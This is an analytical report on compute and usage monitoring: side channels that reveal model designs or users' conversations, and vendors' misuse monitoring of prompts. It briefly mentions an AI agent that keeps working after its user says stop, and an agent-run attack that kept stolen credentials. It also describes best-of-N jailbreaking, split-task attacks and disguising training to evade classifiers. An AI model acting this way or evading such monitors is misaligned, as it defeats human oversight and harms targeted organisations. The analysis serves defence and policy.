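| All 10,000 | 19 | 499 | 3.7% |
| The 400 largest | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| The 100 largest | 19 | 4 | 83% |

The filter needs only billing records, so it reduces the number of investigations without collecting anything new. But it has to add up all the accelerators a customer uses, because a developer could split one training run into many small jobs. It also needs a margin for error in the peak rate and utilisation.

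Small experiments are easy to exclude by size, but the classifier may perform worse on the jobs that remain, because a large inference service may use as many accelerators as a reportable training run. The remaining false flags would also affect companies with especially valuable secrets. Four unnecessary inspections of leading developers' code could do more damage than hundreds of inspections of small experiments, so the provider would still need strict limits on follow-up.

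If a customer can disguise training as permitted work, the provider cannot fully trust the absence of a flag and may want to inspect the contents of jobs that the classifier has passed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that classifying work from power draw and similar measurements would probably be difficult if a state were trying to cheat on a treaty. They suggest it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them collect correctly labelled examples from the machines they were monitoring.

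## What usage measurements can reveal about models and data

An observer can infer hidden facts about a workload from physical effects such as power and heat, although supporters of compute monitoring often argue that telemetry is safe to collect because it is not content. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, call their nine GPU counters "privacy-preserving" because the counters measure such effects and give no access to weights, training data or training settings. Yet they also cite an experiment that recovered the layout of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables. On the MIT Supercloud, classifiers could usually identify which of 26 networks a job was running from about a minute of sensor readings. A customer with an unreleased design could consider such an identification a leak.

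Security researchers call an indirect signal of this kind a side channel. Their experiments usually give the observer little access, such as another customer's account on the same machine, a probe near the chip, or a view of network traffic. A compute provider can often take the same readings more easily, so the results indicate what a provider could learn if it tried.

### Power and temperature

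A chip draws more power when more of its circuits are switching, so its power draw depends on the work it is doing. Its temperature slowly follows its power draw. A language model processes the prompt, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Scher and Thiergart explain that processing the prompt draws more power than generating the answer, because it keeps the arithmetic units busy, while generation is limited more by memory speed. A larger model needs more computation for each token.

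In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used power and temperature readings to identify models running on an Nvidia A40, a data center GPU. They assumed the attacker rents a share of the same GPU as the victim and has no administrator rights. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool gave them seven readings a second. They made 100 two-minute recordings of each model, trained a neural network on most of them and tested it on the rest.

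The targets included eight published language models from four families. The software identified the right family 89% of the time on average. Within one family, T5, it always identified the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate the words in a text to one another. It also always distinguished two of Meta's models by their number of layers. Accuracy in identifying the family stayed at about 89% when another program ran on the GPU at the same time. For eight vision models, it was about 85%.

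These figures are less impressive than they look. Half of the language models belonged to the T5 family, so always guessing T5 would have been right half the time. The largest models had about 3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has. The software also chose from a list of previously recorded models. This would help a competitor check whether a rival was running a particular published model, but it would not help them work out a design that nobody outside the rival had recorded.

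Knowing a model's design can also help an attacker fool it. Chaudhuri and colleagues built substitutes for two vision models from their inferred designs, then altered images until the substitutes misread them. The same images fooled the original models in 83% to 99% of cases.

Nvidia told the researchers that customers should disable telemetry for more sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and GPUs divided among several customers. Dividing a GPU gives each customer a separate share of its processor and memory, but the power sensor still measures the whole chip's power use.

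Faster physical measurements can reveal much more. *BarraCUDA* (2023) shows how to recover a neural network's weights from the electromagnetic emissions of an edge GPU, a small chip used inside devices. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) targets prompts and outputs on similar hardware. It explains that emissions differ between tokens because the model performs a slightly different calculation for each one. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite work that reconstructed users' text from the routing inside mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their parts.

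### Memory traffic and links between chips

A model reads weights and earlier results from memory for every token it generates. Other programs on the same server may have to wait for that traffic, and an attacker can time the delays.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026) tests a timing attack on a server whose GPUs belong to different customers. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own data from the server's main memory and times each read. The reads slow down while a language model on a neighbouring GPU is generating text. The attacker could use the length of each slowdown to rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. If the model's refusals were consistently shorter than its other answers, the attacker could also infer whether it had refused a request. The attack worked across separate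 processes, containers and user accounts.

*PAGE404* (2026) describes a similar attack within a shared GPU, using delays when the system moves blocks of memory. The attacker estimated the lengths of prompts and answers for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, from recordings of 20 prompts. The attacker had to know which model was running, and the model handled one request at a time. Commercial services usually process many users' requests together, which would make it harder to measure any single one.

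Large models also generate traffic between chips. If a model does not fit on one accelerator, the developer divides it among several, which exchange intermediate results. In training, the accelerators also combine their changes to the weights at each step. The amount and timing of this traffic depend on how the developer divided the work, which the developer may treat as a trade secret. *NVBleed* (2025) found that counters on the links between Nvidia GPUs, which record only how many bytes crossed a link, leaked activity patterns from one virtual machine to another on a cloud server with four V100s.

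### Performance counters

Different layers of a neural network need different mixtures of arithmetic and memory access, so a chip's performance counter readings change as the chip moves from one layer to the next.

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes several attacks that use usage measurements. In one, virtual machines took turns on a GPU, and the attacker worked out the victim network's sequence of layers and some of its settings. Another used counters or memory-use figures to identify the websites a person was visiting and to infer when the person pressed each key. These readings followed one person's activity closely because the browser was using the GPU to draw pages. Readings from an accelerator that serves thousands of users at once would not track an individual this closely.

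According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, newer Nvidia GPUs often disable detailed counters or reserve them for administrators. That protects customers from one another, but a provider that controls the machine may still be able to turn the counters on.

How much performance counters reveal depends on how detailed they are. Rahman and Tajdari describe another monitoring system, WAVE, which used 24 detailed counters to identify the family of model performing inference, with 87% to 93% accuracy. WAVE's developers also present it as preserving privacy, but a customer may not want its provider to know which kind of model it runs. Collecting the counters made programs 13 to 54 times slower, so a provider could hardly use them continuously on a commercial cluster.

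### Packet sizes and timing

Encryption hides a message's content but not its length. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) states that in common internet protocols, the length of the encrypted data depends only on the length of the original and on public settings. Chatbots make the leak worse by sending an answer while they are still generating it. If each network packet carries one token, the packet's size reveals the number of letters in that token.

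*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn those sizes back into text. Many sentences can fit the same sequence of word lengths, so the researchers trained a language model to choose the most likely one. The model used earlier sentences as context and had learned the target chatbot's writing style. On encrypted traffic from ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, the method accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and inferred the topic of 55%. The observer needed no access to the user's device or the company's servers.

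*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether software could recognise the topic of a prompt from the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets, without reconstructing any text. The researchers sent each of 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, asking each version 100 times and mixing in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained the software on this traffic and tested it on wordings it had not seen.

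They scored the software on a measure that combines how many target conversations it found with how many of its flags were correct. Random guessing would score about 50%. The best result was above 98% for 12 models according to the paper's table, or 17 according to its text. Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest score, 71%. The software could usually identify the target conversations from packet sizes alone.

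McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the method would work if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. The experiment was too small to establish that. Even if the software had raised no false alarms in 11,716 unrelated conversations, its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms for every target conversation, and more than 90% of all alarms would be false. An internet provider or government could still use the method to choose people for closer surveillance, especially if it watched the same person for a long time.

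Both attacks require the size of each packet in one user's connection, and McDonald and Bar Or also used the times between packets. A workload monitor has little reason to keep this information, because a provider can tell training from inference by counting the bytes that pass between nodes each minute. The risk comes from keeping a full packet log because it might be useful later.

### Size, timing, weights and personal data

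The table separates very different losses of confidentiality that people often treat as one when they argue about whether telemetry "leaks". It also compares the readings used to obtain each result with ordinary telemetry taken once a second.

| What an observer learns | Main evidence | Finer than ordinary telemetry? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's size or design | Chaudhuri and colleagues identified models from power and temperature | Slightly, at seven readings a second | Good for known, small models; weak for unreleased large ones |
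| The timing and scale of a training run | Bills, and sudden changes in power and traffic | No | Strong, though it rests on arithmetic more than experiments |
| A copy of the weights | *BarraCUDA* recovered them from an edge GPU | Yes, far finer | Weak for data centers |
| Personal data | McDonald and Bar Or recognised conversation topics | Yes, it needs every packet's size or timing | Strong for someone watching the network; weak for chip telemetry |

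**Timing and scale.** Almost any monitoring scheme will collect some business information. Scher and Thiergart point out that when a training run begins, many idle chips may start work together, causing a sudden rise in power, memory use and network traffic. Similar changes may occur when the chips save a checkpoint. While Meta was training Llama 3.1 405B, the data center's power draw jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. A competitor with hourly figures could learn when a run started, how often it stopped and when it ended.

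The amount of computation is just as easy to estimate. If 38,000 accelerators run for 90 days, they use 82 million accelerator-hours, worth about $246 million at $3 an hour. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes roughly that many hours on H100s under the assumptions used earlier. A competitor would learn how much the developer was willing to spend on its next model, and an investor might trade on the information.

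**Design.** Slightly faster readings also contain hints about how the developer trains its model. Kimpson and colleagues, who simulated the power draw of a whole data center, explain that the time between training steps depends on the model's size, the amount of text in each step, the hardware and how the developer divides the work. If a step on those 38,000 accelerators took one second, they would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per step. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and token, so the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens per step would be about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The model could have 130 billion weights and use 16 million tokens per step, or 530 billion weights and 4 million tokens. A competitor could not tell which is right from power readings alone, but one who correctly guessed either number could calculate the other.

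Ordinary telemetry offers no plausible way to copy a large model's weights. An H100 performs hundreds of trillions of operations each second, and a power reading combines their effects into one number. BarraCUDA used rapidly changing emissions from a much smaller chip. The 2024 survey also mentions stolen models with the same parameters as the originals, but an attacker may be able to get these by intercepting the weights on their way to the chip, which would be reading content rather than measuring usage.

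**Personal data.** The evidence that packet records can reveal personal data is much stronger than the evidence that chip readings can. Still, even a few numbers about one request can reveal information. For example, McDonald and Bar Or cite research showing that the number of tokens in an answer can reveal the language of a translation. The risk is lower when readings combine many users, because an hourly total for a busy accelerator cannot show how long one person's answer was.

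A monitoring scheme could also create risks that ordinary telemetry does not. An inspector who used a fast current probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's would have a much more detailed record than a provider normally keeps. Nobody has shown that such a record would reveal the weights of a leading model, but that alone does not justify storing it.

### Collecting less

The usual reply to these concerns is that monitoring can work with far less information. Measuring the power draw of 38,000 chips every second for 90 days produces about 300 billion readings, and recording all nine of Rahman and Tajdari's counters would produce about 2.7 trillion. The regulator may need to know only whether the customer used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

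| Record of the 90-day run | Number of values | What it still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Power of each chip every second | 295 billion | Start, end, interruptions and activity on each chip |
| Hourly average for each chip | 82 million | Much the same, without short changes |
| Daily total for the cluster | 90 | Start, end and daily scale |
| One total for the whole run | 1 | Overall scale |
| Whether the run passed the threshold | 1 yes or no | Only which side of the threshold it was on |

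Compute accounting requires only totals, but workload classification requires measurements of how usage changes over time. Kimpson and colleagues tested how often a single meter for a whole data center must take readings to detect training. In their simulations, two readings a second were enough, but at one reading a second the meter detected only 33% of training runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

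Averaging had the same effect. The meter detected 94% of runs when each reading was averaged over half a second, but only 32% when each was averaged over one second. A one-second average covers about one whole cycle of the rise and fall in training power, so it cancels out the change.

Other kinds of monitoring are less affected by taking readings less often. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked with one reading a second because it had nine counters for each GPU, including memory use, whereas the facility meter measured only power. Its accuracy was about 98% whether it examined five seconds of readings or 30. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept one in 256 of their readings, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%, though this still left about 38,000 readings a second. They also found that the stages of training differ most clearly in changes below 200 cycles a second, which suggests that a much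 slower probe might work.

There is less evidence on how coarsening measurements affects leakage. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test fewer than seven readings a second. Less frequent readings might not have protected the victims much, because models running continuously differed in their average power draw, and that difference remains when readings are averaged over longer periods. The temperatures they measured changed slowly anyway.

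McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of blurring network traffic. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested this on. But OpenAI's GPT-4o mini remained vulnerable, with the attack's score falling only from 98.2% to 94.8%. The attack also scored 83.5% against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time. Adding random text to each packet lowered the score for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Inserting fake packets lowered the score for OpenAI's version from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their services.

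Taking facility meter readings less often is a bad compromise. At about one reading a second, the meter could no longer detect training, but a competitor could still learn the timing and scale of a run from one reading a day. It is better to take readings as fast as the classifier needs, process them on site and limit what data leaves the building.

Kimpson's monitor for a single H200 took about 200,000 readings a second, but reduced each five-second stretch of nearly a million readings to 25 summary numbers and then to one score. It raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive scores were too high. An on-site device that worked this way could delete the readings within seconds and report only the alarm.

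The choice of summary numbers also affects confidentiality. Kimpson, like Gargiulo and Kulp, used measures that ignore the overall level of the current. The software could recognise training from the pattern of changes in the current without recording how much power the chip drew, which helped Chaudhuri and colleagues tell models apart. The pattern might also identify a model, so a designer would have to try to recover the model's design from the 25 numbers before calling them safe.

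If a regulator needs an approximate total, the provider can round it or add random noise. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) uses noise to hide the length of messages between servers, adding random padding scaled to how much one person's data could change that length. The relative overhead halves each time the number of groups in the results doubles, so hiding one contribution adds proportionally little to a large message. Compute totals are harder to hide this way because the secret may be the whole run, not one person's small share of it. Rounding 82 million accelerator-hours to the nearest 10 million would hide small changes but not the scale of the investment.

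Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if a regulator asks often enough. Suppose it asks every day whether a customer's run has passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the answer changes from no to yes on day 90. Anyone who knows when the run began can calculate its average speed. Asking about several thresholds on the same day would narrow down the total number of operations. A rule should therefore limit how often the regulator may ask, which thresholds it may use, and what each answer contains.

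Deleting the readings also makes mistakes harder to correct. A customer whose inference service triggers an alarm may want an expert to examine the evidence, and a regulator may want to know whether the device is working. One solution is to keep the readings on site briefly, encrypted with a key that the provider and the customer must use together. The device deletes them unless there is an alarm, in which case the customer can agree to release the few minutes around it. This would expose much less than releasing 90 days of readings or the training script.

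## Monitoring the prompts and outputs of inference

Power readings may show that a machine is running inference, but not whether a user wants help with a recipe or a cyberattack, so model vendors run software that reads prompts and outputs. Customers with a zero data retention agreement used to expect the vendor to check each request and then discard it. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have introduced systems that can keep the text in storage the customer controls.

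### Why vendors look beyond single requests

A classifier that checks each request in isolation cannot recognize repeated attempts, so an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92%.

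Attackers can also split a task into parts that look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions suggest a planned attack, although an engineer testing the company's defences might ask both.

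*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack of this kind that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic also wants to catch thieves who use a customer's stolen credentials, which is hard without knowing the customer's normal traffic patterns. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

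These examples make a good case that the software needs some memory, but they do not show that it needs to keep the full text of every conversation for 30 days. A count of blocked requests could expose a best-of-N attack without storing any text. Houze's example would require at least a record of topics. Neither announcement gives figures for how many more attacks the company catches by looking across sessions.

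### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. On June 9, it began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts to, and outputs from, its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. These are Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and their successors up to version 5.2. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, so the rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention.

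During the 30 days, classifiers search the stored text for patterns across requests. If they flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it. Under the June rule, the reviewers' software prevents them from exporting, copying or downloading the text, and a log that they cannot alter records every access. After the 30 days, Anthropic automatically deletes the text unless it is part of a safety investigation or must be kept by law. Some customers can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data.

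Anthropic soon loosened the wording. In June, its employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it "for potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. By July, in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the standard was "potential harm", and a flag was only an example of when review was allowed. Anthropic had also removed the sentence about exporting and copying. An automatic flag was now enough for Anthropic to keep text beyond 30 days, and the document did not mention an investigation. Anthropic may not have changed its practice, but it promises customers less in the later text.

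Anthropic's current terms, *API and data retention*, allow the company to keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, much longer than the headline retention period. To limit its exposure, a customer can turn on 30-day storage for a single workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep zero data retention in the others. A law firm could use Fable 5.2 for public research in the workspace with 30-day storage and an older model for client files in one with zero data retention.

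### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company announced a second design, known as EFS. It opened a public beta on November 23. With all its privacy options switched on, EFS works as follows:

1. The customer sends a prompt and Claude answers it. Anthropic still screens individual requests.
2. The prompt and answer go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with a key that the customer controls.
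3. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer can collect the alert from its storage or feed it into its security software.
5. The customer's security team reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

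Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that chooses only customer-owned storage should check whether Anthropic's reviewers can still read flagged conversations.

The customer's key protects the stored copy from a thief or a curious employee, but not from the monitoring software. The software has to read the text, so the customer must let it decrypt the data. The customer can withdraw this permission, but that ends the monitoring and probably the customer's access to the model. The text may also leave the customer's cloud. Anthropic warns that the cloud provider will charge for "data egress", meaning data that leaves its network. When Anthropic runs the monitoring itself, text may be sent out for analysis even though the stored copy stays in place.

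It is also unclear how EFS fits with the two-year rule for flagged text. The current terms list that rule under "Retention regardless of arrangement", so it seems to apply to EFS, which Anthropic sells as a form of zero data retention. Yet Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has moved to the customer's storage. Both could be true if the rule covers only text that the first screening flags before the transfer. A customer with strict duties of confidentiality should ask Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

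EFS gives the customer more work. Suppose a bank's employees and agents run a million sessions a month and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. At half an hour each, the bank would spend 50 hours a month reviewing 100 innocent conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated firms now have to staff these reviews themselves.

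Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen password, but badly when the customer is misusing the model, because the alert warns the culprit and leaves it in charge of the evidence. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering EFS only to eligible organisations. Anthropic also keeps its safety classifiers' results under its existing zero-retention agreements so that it can enforce its usage policy.

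### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced a similar system two weeks before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, previewed Private Safety Processing for business customers who use the company's models through an API, which connects their software to OpenAI's. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

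For customers with zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. In both cases, software looks for patterns across related interactions. When it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and share some of them with OpenAI in an appeal.

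An alert's category and severity reveal far less than a transcript, but they still reveal something about the customer's work. If a drug company's account repeatedly produced biological alerts, OpenAI's staff might infer that the company was working on dangerous pathogens. They could learn little from a single alert, but the dates of a series could show when a project began and how its activity changed.

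The short signal also makes enforcement less reliable. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, a reviewer can read a flagged conversation and see that it was a harmless security exercise. OpenAI's staff cannot, so they must trust the software, wait for the customer's explanation or ask for evidence. Suspending accounts quickly will sometimes cut off innocent customers, but waiting gives an attacker more time. OpenAI could require several alerts before it suspends an established customer, but a customer whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers the same false alert would still be suspended.

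OpenAI makes one exception to its promise that staff will not see content. Even for customers with zero data retention, it keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them. US law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind. The exception is easy to defend, but it shows that a customer's encryption keys cannot prevent all access to content, because OpenAI's systems must have an image in readable form to process it and can save a copy then. The software could also wrongly flag a medical photograph of a child, and OpenAI's staff would then see a picture that the family had meant only for a doctor.

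The table compares the three designs, with EFS shown as it works when the customer has chosen all the privacy options.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI under the second option |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing the text, unless the customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
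| What software reads | Prompts and outputs from the past 30 days | Prompts and outputs in a rolling window | Prompts and outputs from related interactions |
| What the vendor's staff can see | Flagged conversations | No conversations | Category and severity, plus suspected child abuse images |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI in brief |
| Who can act | Anthropic | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic | OpenAI, subject to the customer's appeal |

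All three designs count as inspection by the standard applied earlier to Google's scan for cryptocurrency miners, because software reads the full text. A customer can switch off Google's scan and keep its virtual machines, but one that refuses these checks may lose access to the vendor's best models.

### Whether "zero retention" still fits

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade article, that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Confidentiality depends on what the system retains and who holds it.

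When the customer stores the text, "zero retention" is accurate only for the vendor. The older agreements let a company send a prompt and use the answer without anyone keeping a copy of either, but EFS requires someone to keep one. The Stack reported in September that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. A court can order the customer to hand over these logs, and hackers who break into its cloud account can steal them if they can also use the key. A company that kept no such logs before is therefore more exposed in some ways, even though its vendor holds less.

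OpenAI's second option is further from the ordinary meaning, because OpenAI would hold the text, though encrypted. OpenAI appears to recognise this, since its announcement uses "ZDR deployments" only for storage that the customer controls.

A vendor could store less by keeping a label for each session instead of the text. Suppose a session takes up 200 kilobytes and its label, containing an account number, a time and a few risk scores, takes up 50 bytes. A million sessions would then need 50 megabytes instead of 200 gigabytes. But the vendor could search old labels only for the risks scored at the time. It also could not use a label to clear an innocent user, because the label omits the text that would explain the flag. In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia saw this choice as the main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case,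 while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

Zero data retention had exceptions even before vendors began linking sessions. For Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic's *Zero data retention* makes exceptions for complying with the law and combating misuse. Anthropic's current API terms list other material that remains:

| Material | How long Anthropic may keep it |
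|---|---|
| Numerical representations of prompts, held in memory to speed up repeated requests | Until the cache expires |
| The template for an answer in a fixed format | Up to 24 hours after its last use |
| Large batches of requests | 29 days |
| Data in the containers where Claude runs code | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Flagged prompts and outputs | Up to two years |

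Zero data retention does not cover batches, code containers or uploaded files, and a customer can use some of these features by accident. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block them. A programmer who uploads a client's file through the wrong function could leave it on Anthropic's machines even though the contract provides for zero retention. For organisations that use Anthropic's health-data settings, however, the API rejects most requests that involve unapproved features. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* describes similar gaps at OpenAI, where stored conversations, files and batches follow separate rules.

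EFS closes some of these gaps by removing features. Anthropic refuses new batches from EFS customers and does not run its managed agents for them. Customers who use their own key with a Covered Model also cannot get answers in a fixed format. Anthropic promised that the safeguards would not change the model's behaviour, prices or rate limits. That may be true, but losing batches could still be expensive for a company that processes thousands of documents overnight.

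Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. OpenAI's central claim is that its system traces patterns while no employee reads the text. The Next Web observed in August that nobody outside the company could test this claim before it published a technical white paper, which it had planned for September. Anthropic's June and July policies also referred readers to a white paper on its security controls, but the October edition of its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* no longer does. A white paper can show that a design makes sense, but a customer would need an independent audit or proof from the hardware to know whether the vendor runs that design. Gogia likewise considered the architecture feasible and verification the hard part.

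### The same model through a cloud provider

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the company that monitors its prompts and outputs may depend on the product, and the product names do not make this obvious. AWS is the data processor for Amazon Bedrock, meaning the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product. Google Cloud also offers two versions, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. Anthropic is the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models.

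Under Bedrock's own abuse monitoring, AWS staff may read flagged text from some models. According to Pogorelec, AWS operates EFS for Bedrock customers, and all the data stays within AWS. The customer then has one fewer company to trust, but AWS must run the detection well enough to satisfy both the customer and Anthropic.

In its June policy, Anthropic promised that text retained through Bedrock would stay "in your AWS environment". By July, it promised only that the text would stay "in AWS". Customers might have taken the June wording to mean that the text would remain in their own account, under their own controls. The July wording also allows the text to be kept in an account that AWS controls.

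Covered Models on Foundry are subject to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule as well as the automated classifiers that Microsoft may run on its AI services. Retention depends on the subscription, so a company with zero data retention must open a separate subscription to use these models. EFS was not available on Foundry when the beta opened, although Anthropic had included the platform in its September plans. A hospital that relied on Azure might therefore have to accept 30-day storage, use an older model or sign up with another cloud provider.

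### How customers reacted

Many companies could not or would not accept the June rule. The Next Web described the storage it required as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* went further, reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This overstates the legal problem, because the GDPR allows a supplier to store personal data for 30 days if there is a legal basis, a suitable contract and adequate protection.

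Anthropic describes the objections in more practical terms. A company must notify all its customers and update contracts when it adds a supplier that will hold sensitive data. Many regulated firms also restrict who may see certain material, such as privileged legal advice, information that could move a share price, or drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that the firms' own reviewers have to read this material.

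Some technology companies worried more about their trade secrets. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, citing The Information, reported that companies were demanding assurances about their data or limiting which models employees could use and for which tasks. They feared that the vendors would train models on their intellectual property, and were unsure what metadata (data about their use of the service) the vendors collected.

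Both vendors replied that they do not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI added that it uses metadata only to understand how customers use its services, and Anthropic said that it aggregates and anonymises such information. A company can trust the answer on training and still object to 30-day storage, because stored text may leak or reach a reviewer. The answers on metadata are weaker, because neither vendor gives customers a list of what it collects, and even the number and length of requests can show when a company starts a large software project. Aggregation helps only if it combines data from many companies, since a total for Nvidia alone would still be information about Nvidia.

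In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It defended the rule as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". A few weeks later, it promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. Anthropic apparently accepted a period without the monitoring it had called essential for those customers. This decision makes more sense if it considered large, known companies less dangerous than other customers, but then it could have exempted them in June.

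Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. In the announcement, Wells Fargo praises an arrangement where the bank keeps the logs and keys while Anthropic operates the detection. The endorsement shows that the design solves a real problem for banks, though Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and they commented before the public beta. Text from Covered Models must still normally be stored for 30 days, and EFS mainly changes where it is stored, so the CX Today headline that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement is an overstatement.

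### The end user's position

The customer in these arrangements is a company, but the text is often about other people. Abridge, one of the firms that helped OpenAI shape its design, makes software that writes medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A patient's words may pass from the hospital to a company such as Abridge and then to a model vendor. The patient has no contract with the vendor and may never have heard of it.

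Under a rule like Anthropic's from June, the vendor would keep the patient's words for 30 days, and its reviewers could see them if they were flagged. Storing them with the customer is better for the patient if the customer is the hospital, which already holds the medical record. But if the customer is the software company, "customer-controlled" means that company stores the words and its security team receives the alert. Neither the hospital nor the patient gains any control unless their own contracts provide it.

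A hospital's own security staff would not normally read medical notes, but someone investigating a flagged session might learn of a patient's addiction or pregnancy while looking for a stolen password. An employee who asks a company's assistant about a health problem faces a similar risk, and may mind more if a colleague reads the conversation than if a stranger at Anthropic does. EFS lets a company decide who reviews its alerts, so a hospital could give the job to people who already have permission to see patient records. The hospital could also tell patients and staff that these reviews happen.

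None of the three designs gives the end user an alert or a right of appeal. OpenAI lets the customer contest a decision, but a customer may find it easier to block one user than to argue on that person's behalf. If OpenAI suspends the customer's whole account, everyone who depends on it loses the service because of one person's prompts. Vendors could reduce the harm by requiring customers to hear the user's explanation before acting, except in emergencies.

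Linking sessions also creates a reason to identify people. A company with a million users may send all their requests through one account, so the monitoring software cannot determine whether two suspicious questions came from the same person unless the company attaches an identifier. A random number would be enough, and only the company would need to know whose it was. Anthropic separately lets companies create profiles of their end customers. These profiles contain no prompts or outputs, but zero data retention does not cover them, and Anthropic keeps them under its standard policy until the company deletes them.

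Customers can also remove personal details before sending a prompt. OpenAI has released a small model called Privacy Filter, which finds details such as names, addresses, account numbers and passwords so that software can mask them. A hospital could run it on its own machines. However, masking names does not always hide a person's identity. If a note describes the mayor of a small town who has a rare disease, many readers could identify the patient without a name. If the hospital masked the disease as well, the model receiving the prompt could no longer help much with the treatment.

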